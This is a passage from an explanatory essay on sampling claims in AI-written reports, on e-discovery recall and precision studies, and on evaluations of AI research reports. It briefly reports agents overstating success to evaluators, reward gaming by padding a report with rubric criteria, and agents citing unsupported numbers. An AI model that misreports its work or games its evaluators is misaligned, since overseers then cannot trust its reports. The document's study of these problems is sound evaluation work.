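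Under this rule, 35 correct claims in a row are enough to accept a report, and two errors in the first five are enough to reject it. A report with 2% errors requires checking about 50 claims on average, compared with about 90 for a fixed sample with the same risks. Neither figure is adjusted for the limited number of claims in one report. Sequential checking saves the most work when reports are either very good or very bad. The official has to fix the rule in advance, because if she keeps sampling after a bad start until the error rate looks tolerable, she will accept almost any report.

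The comparison with factories breaks down in one respect. Screws in a box are interchangeable, but the claims in a report are not.

### Sampling by section or type of claim

If the official suspects that errors are more common among figures than among other statements, she can use a *stratified* sample, dividing the claims into groups and drawing from each one separately. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims are figures, and five of the six errors are among them. If she draws in proportion, taking 6 figures and 24 other claims, her chance of drawing no error is 52%, hardly better than before. Drawing 20 figures and 10 other claims lowers that chance to 12%.

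A wrong guess does little harm in this example. If five of the errors are among the other statements instead, her chance of drawing none is 54%, about the same as with a simple random sample. A simple random sample is still better if she has no idea where errors are likely or wants an error rate that is easy to calculate.

A reviewer who samples one group more heavily than another has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose she finds two errors in 20 figures from a group that makes up 20% of the total, and none in 10 figures from the other 80%. The estimated error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0%, or 2%. Dividing the two errors by all 30 figures would give 6.7%.

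Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used this design to see what an automatic checker had missed. A second AI model re-examined 300 claims that the checker had accepted and disputed 11. A medical expert then judged all 11 of those and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong:

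(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The paper says that ignoring the weights would roughly triple the estimate, but its own figures give an unweighted estimate of 5%, about one and a half times the weighted estimate. Both estimates also assume that the expert's verdicts are correct. If the expert caught 70% of the errors, the true rate would be about 4.5%.

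Claims on which two automatic checkers disagreed were twelve times as likely to be wrong as the others. Grouping claims by whether the checkers disagree therefore looks promising, although there were only 11 disputed claims.

### Neighbouring claims and shared sources

Much of the time spent checking a claim goes to finding its source. Suppose the 300 claims cite 50 sources, six claims each, and the official needs two minutes to find a source and one more to check each claim. In the time it takes to check 30 scattered claims, she can take a *cluster* sample instead, opening 11 random sources and checking all 66 claims that cite them.

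If the six errors come from six different sources, her chance of drawing none falls from 53% to 21%. But if the system misread one source and got all six of its claims wrong, the chance rises to 78%. With *m* claims in all, *c* of them from each source, the sample is worth about

*m* / (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ)

independent claims, where ρ is the correlation between errors from the same source. At ρ = 0.1 her 66 claims are worth 44, and at ρ = 0.5 only 19. Clusters therefore pay when finding sources is slow and errors are isolated. Reading three consecutive pages is the cheapest cluster and usually the worst. HKICPA's *HKSA 530* (2022), the Hong Kong auditing standard, rules out such blocks for most samples because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

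In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers written by AI research agents. They checked by hand whether each of 256 numbers from 18 papers came from the experiment that the paper said it did, and they had to allow for the clustering of numbers within papers. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 (89%) did appear in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, run or statistic. That share falls to 81% after weighting, because they had sampled some kinds of number more heavily than others.

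They also tested a program that certifies numbers as traceable. It was correct on 78 of 85 numbers, or 92%, with an interval of 84% to 97% if the numbers are independent. But numbers in one paper tend to share faults. They therefore took eight papers that they had held back until the program's rules were fixed, resampled whole papers 2,000 times, and recalculated the program's weighted precision each time. The weighted precision was 95%, with an interval of 85% to 100%. Resampling a sample with no errors always gives zero errors, so the official would be better off with the rule of three.

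### Giving important claims a better chance

Auditors often care more about the amount of money in error than about the number of wrong invoices. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they draw individual euros at random and examine the invoice each euro belongs to, so an invoice for €50,000 is fifty times as likely to come up as one for €1,000.

The official can do the same with importance. Suppose she gives the battery life a weight of 50 and each of the other 299 claims a weight of 1, totaling 349. She lines the weights up end to end, picks a random starting point, and selects the claim at every 11.6th unit (349/30). The battery life is certain to be selected, and each ordinary claim has a 9% chance instead of 10%. If every claim she selects is true, she can conclude from the rule of three that wrong claims make up at most about 10% of the report's total weight, however many there are.

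Giving important claims a higher chance of selection helps when the evaluator can tell in advance which claims matter. But she may give too little weight to a claim that looks minor, such as a footnote saying that all costs exclude chargers. Auditors have the same problem when they weight invoices by recorded value, because an invoice recorded at €10 that should be €10,000 is unlikely to be selected.

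*DeepFact* (2026) uses weighted sampling to check AI research reports with hundreds or thousands of claims. It takes 40% of its sample from the most important of five classes of claims and none from the least important, and within each class it favours claims that an automatic checker marks as doubtful. This is a sensible way to use annotators' time, but the sample can't be used to estimate anything about the least important claims.

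When a few claims are crucial, it is better to check all of them than to sample. PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. The official could check all ten claims behind the recommendation and draw 20 from the other 290. There would be no sampling risk for the ten, and if the 20 contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among the 290 would be about 15%.

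None of these designs will reveal that the report leaves out winter. The PCAOB makes the same point about accounts: an auditor cannot find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones, and should instead sample a source that includes the missing entries, such as shipping documents. The official could pick random pages from the manufacturer's manual and check whether the report covers what is on them. Lawyers do something similar when they sample the documents a search has discarded.

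### Why the opening and the conclusion are not a sample

Busy readers often check a few claims in the opening and the conclusion. This is *convenience sampling*, and the formulas in this section don't apply to it, because claims in the middle have no chance of being selected. If all six errors lie between pages 10 and 30, the official will miss them however many claims she checks in the opening and conclusion.

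Picking claims by eye from all over the report is better, but people tend to avoid claims that are hard to look up. The PCAOB accepts this *haphazard* selection as a way to get a representative sample, while the HKICPA considers it unsuitable for drawing statistical conclusions. Random number generators are free, so the official has little reason to pick claims by eye.

The beginning and end of a report may also be better than its middle. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, an AI judge had only two or three criteria per paper for whether numbers were traceable. It failed Claude Opus 5.5 on 14% of these criteria, close to the 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the certifying program could trace only 14% of all the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. The program misses many traceable numbers, though about as often for Sol as for the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues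 hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at headline figures, which Opus reported correctly.

Reading the opening and conclusion is still useful for finding the claims the recommendation depends on, but it doesn't give an error rate for the rest of the document.

### Spot checks as a training signal

A developer who trains a model on spot checks doesn't need to find every error, as long as errors lower the model's reward on average. If readers check a random tenth of the claims and catch 70% of the errors in that sample, they penalise 7% of all errors. An error that makes the report read better will then still raise the average reward unless the penalty is more than about 14 times the gain. The developer can multiply each penalty by ten, which makes the average penalty the same as if readers had checked every claim, but this makes training noisier.

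The sample has to be unpredictable. If readers always check the first 30 claims, training rewards the model for getting those right but not for improving the rest. Readers also have to check the sampled claims against the evidence. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who accepts an agent's claim of success rewards the agent's description of the work instead of the work itself.

Sampling works much better against common errors than rare ones. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 reports. If half of them contain a misquoted price, readers will penalise the error about 35 times, which is plenty for the model to learn from. If one report in the 1,000 contains a fatal error about the safety of the batteries, there is a 93% chance that nobody penalises it. To train against such an error, the developer has to look for it deliberately, for example by having readers check every safety claim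 in every report.

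## Lawyers' review of large document collections

The official could check all 300 claims in 15 hours, but lawyers in a large lawsuit often can't check every document. Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute from the other, which is called *discovery*. Discovery of electronic documents is called *e-discovery*, which Oard and Webber (2013) survey in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*. Baron (2007), in *The TREC Legal Track*, describes a hypothetical request with 1,726 paragraphs and 20 million emails to search. At 30 seconds an email, one lawyer would need more than 80 years of full-time work.

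*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) explains that US federal rules treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but also require courts to limit discovery when the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Handing over too many documents is also risky because they may include confidential advice to the client. In one case, a company lost its right to keep such advice private partly because it produced over 30% too many documents. Lawyers therefore care about both recall and precision, which researchers have been measuring since the 1980s.

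### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword search on nearly 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had over 75% of the relevant documents.

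Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few. They sampled the parts where they expected to find many relevant documents and gave these samples to the lawyers, who did not know that their searches had missed them. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, precision averaged 79% and recall only 20%, with only one search reaching 75% recall. Average recall would be even lower if there were relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

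The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but employees who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Blair and Maron also traced one technical term, "trap correction", through the collection and found that other writers called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

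Searchers also lost documents by narrowing their searches. Many single words returned over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words that a document had to contain. Blair and Maron give an example in which a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search with *k* words then finds a relevant document with probability (0.7 × 0.7)^*k*, which is 49% for one word and under 3% for five. This assumes the words are independent. A document that contains one is probably more likely to contain the others, so the real loss is smaller.

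The lawyers were good at judging the documents they retrieved. When Blair and Maron showed them some of the same sets again, their verdicts were almost perfectly consistent. But four in five of the documents they saw were relevant, and they couldn't see what their searches had missed. Gerard Salton, a pioneer of text search, objected that broader searches could have found more relevant documents, though with some loss of precision. That may be true, but people who believe they already have 75% of the relevant documents have little reason to broaden a search. In a later experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

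### How often reviewers agree

To measure recall, someone has to decide which documents are relevant, and people often disagree about that. Search researchers measure agreement by *overlap*, which is the number of documents both people marked as relevant divided by the number at least one of them marked. The two officials who each flagged 20 claims, 10 of them the same, had an overlap of 10/30, or 33%, although their raw agreement was 90%.

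Ellen Voorhees (2000) compared which documents professional search experts judged relevant to 49 topics. Overlap between pairs of experts ranged from 42% to 49%. She concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper bound for any search system, because one expert matched another's choices only that well. The bound depends on using one person's judgments as the reference answer, and a system that learned that person's preferences could exceed it.

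Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) studied a review in which more than 200 lawyers had examined about two million documents for a US Department of Justice investigation of the merger between Verizon and MCI. Two new teams of professional reviewers each judged the same random sample of 5,000 documents. The teams disagreed on 1,487 of them, and Oot, who was also a senior litigator at Verizon, settled those disagreements. Two companies also classified the documents with software. The table shows each team's recall and precision against two reference answers, as Grossman and Cormack calculated or reported them.

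| Team | Against the litigator's rulings: recall, precision | Against the original review: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|
| A (people) | 77%, 61% | 49%, 20% |
| B (people) | 84%, 56% | 53%, 18% |
| C (software) | – | 46%, 27% |
| D (software) | – | 53%, 30% |

Changing the reference answer cut the human teams' measured precision by about 40 percentage points. The software's advantage over people was only about 10 points, so it is hard to tell whether that advantage was real. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) considers the original review a poor standard because so many different lawyers had contributed to it. But the litigator's rulings were not a fair standard for the comparison either, because one of the software companies had used them. His rulings also made the human teams look better than they were, because he saw only the documents on which the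 teams disagreed, and a relevant document that both had missed counted as irrelevant.

Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents. All seven gave the same verdict on only 43% of them, with 9% unanimously relevant and 34% unanimously irrelevant. Unanimity among seven groups can be this low even when each group is fairly accurate. If each group were right 89% of the time, and the groups erred independently, all seven would be right on only about 44% of the documents.

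### Technology-assisted review, step by step

In *technology-assisted review*, people judge some of the documents and software uses their verdicts to predict the rest. A typical review goes as follows:

1. Lawyers collect a first set of documents, the *seed*, by keyword search or at random, and label each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which words and combinations of words distinguish the two groups.
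3. It scores the unread documents and ranks them from most to least likely to be relevant.
4. People read and label documents from the top of the ranking.
5. The software learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again.
6. The team stops when the top of the ranking contains few relevant documents, or when a sample suggests that recall is high enough.

In some versions, the lawyers finish training the software before the main review, and the ranking then stays fixed. In *continuous active learning*, steps 3 to 5 repeat until the review ends. People therefore spend most of their time on documents that are likely to be relevant, and the software uses every verdict to help choose the next ones.

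In 2014 Cormack and Grossman tested whether the documents used to train review software should be chosen at random or by methods such as keyword search and active learning, which Tredennick considers one of the more important questions in the field. They argued strongly against random selection. A likely reason is that random samples can contain too few relevant documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a lawyer who labels 1,000 random documents gives the software only about ten relevant examples.

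People may not need to help choose the documents either. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) re-examined a 2016 evaluation in which a fully automatic selection method scored 0.71, while two efforts in which people assisted scored 0.67 and 0.51.

Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo used an early form of the continuous method in 2009, with a program designed to filter spam. Across four requests, the team first searched by hand and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. It then judged about 50,000 documents in the order the program suggested, at three seconds each, using a screen that showed only the text and recorded each verdict with a single keystroke. The work took about 30 hours per request.

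The ranking can miss relevant documents that use unfamiliar terms, a problem similar to the one Blair and Maron found. The software ranks documents higher when they resemble those already marked relevant. If everyone in one office wrote "air truck" and the team has not yet seen any of those documents, they may all stay near the bottom of the ranking, and the team may stop reviewing before reaching them.

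### The 2011 comparison

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search experiments hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 its Legal Track gave eleven teams seven mock requests for documents and a collection of 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal any judgment, and a senior lawyer made the final decision.

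Grossman and Cormack treated the reviewers' first verdicts as a manual review. They compared those verdicts with the results of two teams, Waterloo and a company called H5, on the five requests those teams had taken on.

| Documents about | Manual reviewers | Technology-assisted: recall, precision | Manual: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 78%, 91% | 76%, 5% |
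| Deals under an accounting rule | Students | 67%, 88% | 80%, 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 87%, 69% | 25%, 13% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76%, 84% | 37%, 26% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76%, 91% | 79%, 89% |
| Average | | 77%, 85% | 59%, 32% |

The two teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection for each request. Their average precision was clearly better, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant.

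Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents, on document destruction or football, that the professionals had missed. They judged that 65% of the misses were plain errors, such as passing over an email containing "I'll be shredding", 31% came from misreading the instructions, and only 4% were debatable. But the 211 included only documents that a technology-assisted team had found and the senior lawyer had accepted. Any borderline documents the lawyer rejected were excluded, so 4% probably understates how often the right answer was open to dispute.

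Other researchers disagree about the cause, according to the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). Webber, Chandar and Carterette found that the chance of disagreement depended strongly on the document's rank in a search system's results, which fits the view that relevance is a matter of degree. Asking the senior lawyer who defines relevance can settle some doubts, but very few teams used much of the ten hours they had for this. The senior lawyers recalled this with surprise in reflections for the TREC Legal Track.

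### Which teams, and whose answers

Keeling and colleagues object that Grossman and Cormack compared the best software teams with ordinary reviewers. Across all 24 sets of results that the eleven teams submitted, precision averaged 51% and recall averaged 41%, lower than the manual reviewers' recall of 59%. The comparison is rough because the teams' averages cover all seven requests and the manual reviewers' figure covers only five. Grossman and Cormack had said that they chose the two teams most likely to show that technology-assisted review *can* beat manual review. Their result supports that claim, but it does not show that a firm buying such software should expect to do better.

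People at Waterloo read every document the team submitted and could remove the program's mistakes. The high precision therefore reflects the work of both the people and the software, and the data do not separate their contributions.

The reference answer raises a harder problem, because only the technology-assisted teams could appeal, so the senior lawyers knew whom each ruling would favour. The teams won about 90% of their appeals on average, which could mean that the reviewers had made many mistakes or that the teams persuaded the lawyers to adopt their view of relevance. One of the two teams in the comparison contested more than half of the verdicts it disagreed with, and the other contested 97.5%.

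Grossman and Cormack point to biases in the other direction. Reviewers had more detailed instructions than the teams, and they judged a sample with a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, which should have made those documents easier to notice. Some of the reviewers' errors were also never appealed, so they counted as correct.

The information scientist William Webber reanalysed the data in 2011. TREC had sampled very lightly from the documents that no team had flagged, so each sampled document stood for many others, and one successful appeal could count up to 150 times as much as another. A reviewer who correctly marks 100 documents with a weight of 1, and wrongly marks one with a weight of 150, has a precision of 100/250, or 40%, instead of 99%. Without the weights, the students' precision on one request rose from 5% to 41%. The weights are needed to estimate performance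 on the whole collection, so the 41% shouldn't replace the 5%, but the gap shows that a few rulings could change the estimate greatly.

Webber also removed the reviewers who had marked an unusually high or low share of documents as relevant, and gave their work to more reliable reviewers. This generally improved the manual results for every request except one, so better supervision might have narrowed the gap. Keeling and colleagues partly blamed inexperienced students, but students had two of the better recall figures and professionals had the two worst.

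Keeling and colleagues ran a test on a case with more than 10 million documents. They reported that having lawyers check the software's selections raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that these figures were wrong and that the group's article omitted the data needed to correct them. Keeling's group admitted that one data point was wrong but stood by its conclusion.

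In 2017, Cormack and Grossman again found in favour of technology-assisted review, this time compared with review by experts. The evidence is stronger for using software to choose what people read than for removing people from the review. It also has little bearing on current practice, because hardly any firm now has people read everything. Keeling and colleagues suggest it would be more useful to compare technology-assisted review with people's review of keyword search results.

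### How the courts came to accept it

The rules require a reasonable and proportionate effort, so courts did not need proof that the software was perfect. In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck approved technology-assisted review in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a New York case. He wrote that a review method should have higher recall and precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* lists his opinion among those citing their 2011 article. Judge Shira Scheindlin also cited the article in 2012, in a case against US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Krause credits the article with helping to bring the method into litigation.

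Peck's standard is comparative. Lawyers used to assume that people who read every document would find nearly all the relevant ones, so any faster method looked like a compromise. Measurements of human recall ended that assumption, even though critics could fault every one of them. A court must still decide whether a particular review was good enough, which requires an estimate of how many relevant documents the lawyers missed.

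### Testing the discarded pile

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. The lawyers produce 15,000, and 6,000 of those are relevant. Their recall is 60% and their precision 40%. To check the result, they draw a random sample from the 985,000 documents they discarded, which is called an *elusion test*. The 4,000 relevant documents they missed make up about 0.4% of the discarded documents.

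A lawyer could tell a judge that 99.6% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, and it would be true. But if her team had found nothing at all, the figure would still have been 99%. The rate in the discarded pile has to be turned into a number of missed documents before it says anything about recall:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + rate × size of discarded pile)

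Here that is 6,000 / (6,000 + 0.00406 × 985,000), or 60%. The rate of relevant documents among those discarded is hard to estimate. A random sample of 300 discarded documents has a 30% chance of containing no relevant ones. A sample of 1,500 contains about six on average. If it contains exactly six, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 1,400 to 8,600, so recall could be between 41% and 81%.

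Sampling the whole collection still requires a lot of reading. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, the team needs a random sample that includes about 370 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the team has to read about 37,000 documents to find that many. Blair and Maron avoided this much reading only by settling for an upper limit on recall.

A reviewer's mistakes in reading the sample can distort the recall estimate more than chance does. If she catches every relevant document but wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, she will project, on average, almost 14,000 missed documents instead of 4,000, and estimate recall at 30%. If she marks no irrelevant documents as relevant but catches only 70% of the relevant ones, she will estimate recall at 68%. As in a spot check, a colleague can remove most of the false alarms by rechecking the few flagged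 documents, but finding the overlooked ones would mean rereading the whole sample.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model labels every document from written instructions. If 1% of the documents are relevant, a model that called them all irrelevant would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. A low score can also mislead, because two of Voorhees's experts would have scored only about 65% against each other. A model that scores 65% against one reviewer may therefore be as good as a second reviewer.

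### What carries over to AI outputs

An official who reads a report with forty good citations is in the same position as Blair and Maron's lawyers. She can judge the precision of the AI system's search from the citations, but not its recall.

She could borrow the review loop by first checking the claims a program ranks as most likely to be wrong. She would then sample the claims it passed, as Masimov and colleagues did.

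Training a program to find errors is harder than training one to find documents. Emails about fantasy football tend to share words, but a false sentence such as "the batteries last twelve years" looks just like a true one. A single report with six errors in 300 claims also gives the program almost no errors to learn from. A developer could get more examples by pooling thousands of reports from one system, but these would mainly help the program find the kinds of mistake that the system repeats.

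The larger difference is that lawyers can judge documents separately. Relevance is usually one label per document, and a lawyer can assign it without seeing the others, so two lawyers can divide the collection and add up their results. Officials judging a report cannot just divide its pages, because its quality also depends on how its parts fit together.

Recall also gives every missed item the same weight. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study sorted relevant documents into vital, satisfactory and marginal, and Keeling and colleagues argue that software is unreliable at finding the few documents that lawyers go on to use at trial. A legal team may reasonably settle for 75% of the relevant emails, because the important facts often appear in more than one email. That reasoning doesn't help an official who catches 75% of a report's errors but misses the one in the battery life.

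The methods fit best where the judgment is about relevance, as in a report's choice of sources. Someone can decide, one study at a time, whether research on range in cold weather belongs in the bus report. The official can run her own searches, preferably with words that the report does not use, to estimate how many such studies the system missed.

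## Judging AI-written research reports and literature reviews

The bus report can mislead the council even if every claim in it is true. For example, it might accurately cite eight manufacturers' studies of battery life but leave out four independent studies with worse results.

Besides looking for such gaps, the official has to judge the synthesis, meaning the conclusions the report draws by combining sources. One study might show that electric buses need fewer repairs, and another that electricity costs less than diesel. If the report concludes from these that electric buses are cheaper to own, it could be wrong even though both studies are right, for instance if each bus needs a replacement battery after eight years. No source states the conclusion, so she can't look it up and has to work out what else must be true for it to hold.

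Studies of AI-written reports and literature reviews have given people very different tasks. *OpenScholar* (2024) had experts compare short literature reviews and say which they preferred. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) had scientists check individual statements from longer reports. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma et al., 2025) had experts write down in advance what a good report should do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) asked researchers to review AI-written papers on questions the researchers had spent months answering themselves.

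| Study | What people decided | Amount of material | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenScholar* | Which of two answers was better | 108 questions, 16 experts | 5 minutes per comparison |
| Mitchener and colleagues | Whether a statement was accurate | 102 statements from 3 reports | – |
| Sharma and colleagues | What a good report should do | More than 2,500 criteria | More than 2,800 hours in total |
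| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether a paper deserved publication | 2 papers | Days per paper |

### Preferences formed in five minutes

OpenScholar is an AI system that searches a collection of scientific papers and writes a review with citations. Its developers had 12 researchers write answers to 108 questions in fields such as genetics and photonics, and the answers took 56 minutes each on average. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the human answers with answers from three AI systems: GPT-4o without any search tool, a version of OpenScholar built on GPT-4o, and a version built on a much smaller model. The experts never judged answers to their own questions.

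| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Rated useful | Organisation (1–5) | Citation score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 70% | 4.63 | 0.7 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 51% | 72% | 3.82 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 80% | 4.47 | 37.5 |

A program calculated the citation score in the last column by checking whether the cited text supported each sentence and combining precision and recall. GPT-4o without search had to produce references from memory, and in separate counts 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. The experts still called 70% of its answers useful and gave it the highest mark for organisation. They also clearly preferred the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to the small version, which had better citations.

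So the experts' preferences did not match the citation checks on the same questions. The experts did not necessarily prefer false answers, because a sentence with an invented reference can be true. The program was also strict, since it could mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation was in an adjacent sentence. An AI judge's ratings of the writing also did not match the citation scores. PaperQA2, another system for literature reviews, had a citation score of 47.2 on these questions, but the AI judge rated its answers below those of GPT-4o without search (3.82 against 4.01 out of 5).

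The experts' explanations suggest why. Of the 59 that the researchers read, 29% gave coverage as a key reason for the preference, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and only 9% citations. Some experts did complain that OpenScholar cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones, faults that only someone who knows the field can see.

Five minutes leaves little time to do more than read the answers, so the experts judging them can hardly have opened many of the cited papers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that in the published version of the study, OpenScholar's two sets of answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, and the human answers averaged 424. At 238 words a minute, reading a human answer takes almost five minutes together with the shorter AI answer and about eight with the longer one. The 2024 version, which reports the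 five minutes, had shorter answers, but reading a pair would still have taken more than four minutes.

Length explains little of the experts' preference for OpenScholar's answers. When the researchers cut the answers to 50 questions to about 333 words each, the experts preferred them or declared a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Agreement between experts was 0.68, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if 0.68 is the raw share of matching verdicts.

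### Statements that scientists tried to reproduce

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert reads a paper in 15 minutes. At that speed, a scientist checking whether Kosmos had used the papers well would need 375 hours to read them.

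Mitchener and colleagues instead asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find evidence for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
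|---|---|---|
| From a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| From the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% makes the reports look more reliable than they are, because readers act on the synthesis, where accuracy was only 58%. If a recommendation depends on three synthesis statements, and each independently has a 58% chance of being accurate, all three will be accurate only about one time in five. The 58% estimate comes from just 19 statements, though, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%.

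Hiding Kosmos's evidence kept a plausible citation from swaying the scientists. It also meant that a scientist who made a different but equally defensible analytic choice could get a different result and mark a sound statement as refuted. That risk is probably greatest for synthesis, which often has no single source to find or calculation to repeat.

Mitchener and colleagues also asked seven academic groups who had worked with Kosmos to judge whole runs. The groups estimated that the findings of one run would have taken them 6.1 months on average, and they rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel. These ratings measure effort and interest, so a scientist could honestly give them to a report whose main conclusion is wrong.

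### What the writer of a rubric can foresee

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that an expert writes before anyone judges the outputs. For the bus report, it might include "gives the range in winter" and "compares costs over the whole life of the bus". Evaluators judge every report on the question by the same criteria, so they can compare systems and see where each one lost marks. Like any list of required facts, a rubric can also reveal omissions.

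Good rubrics take a lot of work. Sharma and colleagues spent an average of more than an hour per criterion, counting all the human work on their project. Leading systems from Google and OpenAI satisfied less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed context that the request only implied or reasoned poorly about what they had found. So a careful expert can write criteria for reasoning as well as for facts.

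*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other projects that need less work from experts. ResearchQA covers 21,400 questions, with about 7.5 criteria each, by drawing many of the criteria from published survey articles. Experts designed the tasks in DeepResearch Bench, but there are only 100, across 22 fields.

Two experts may write different rubrics for the same question. The OpenScholar researchers had two people write separate lists of key points for ten computer science questions, then scored four AI systems' answers with each list. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.60. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers included general marks for qualities such as length and citations, which made up 40% of the total. But the general marks did not depend on who wrote the list, so adding them raises the correlation automatically. If the general marks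 and the key-point marks vary equally and independently, the correlation becomes

(0.4² + 0.6² × 0.60) / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72

even though the two lists agree no better than before. A correlation across four systems is also very uncertain for any one question.

A judge who follows a rubric can only reward what the rubric's writer thought to include. Suppose one report finds that electric buses are too heavy for a bridge on the busiest route. If the rubric doesn't mention bridges, the finding earns no points, and a report without it can score higher by adding a paragraph on a topic the rubric does list, such as air quality. Something similar happened with OpenScholar's rubrics, whose writers often asked for background that the question did not strictly need. This gave language models, which are good at supplying background, an advantage over systems that answered the question directly. The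 researchers warn that future systems could be prompted to cover more criteria without giving better answers. Training a model on rubric scores would encourage the same behavior.

The official could let judges add a criterion when a report reveals something the rubric missed, and then rescore all the reports. The OpenScholar researchers did something similar when they let rubric writers revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI systems. The revised lists may favour whatever those four systems happened to write. Seven or eight criteria also leave most of a long report's claims unexamined, so she would still need to spot-check the claims for accuracy.

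### Authors who judge answers to their own question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who could see faults that nobody had listed in advance. They found the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers were still unpublished. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

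One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference.

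The lead authors then reviewed the finished papers on a form like the conference's, with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, scores and questions. Kirgis and colleagues say such grading takes days but don't give the hours for each review. Their team also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and code, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

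Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen agreed from experience that the tested signals were useless, but he called generalising to all signals a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also offered an alternative alarm, which he recognised as either an existing method or part of another. The alarm's detection score was 0.76 on artificial data and only 0.60 on real data, where guessing gives 0.50.

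Nguyen also found an error spanning two passages, where the main text described one statistical test for the alarm and an appendix described another. A reader has to understand both passages to realise that they describe different tests rather than the same test in different words.

David Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the measure could show success almost by construction. The agent had also picked its five main traits by hand, and the results did not hold when it tried ten. The paper left out an obvious comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. Africa found the prose so dense and hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

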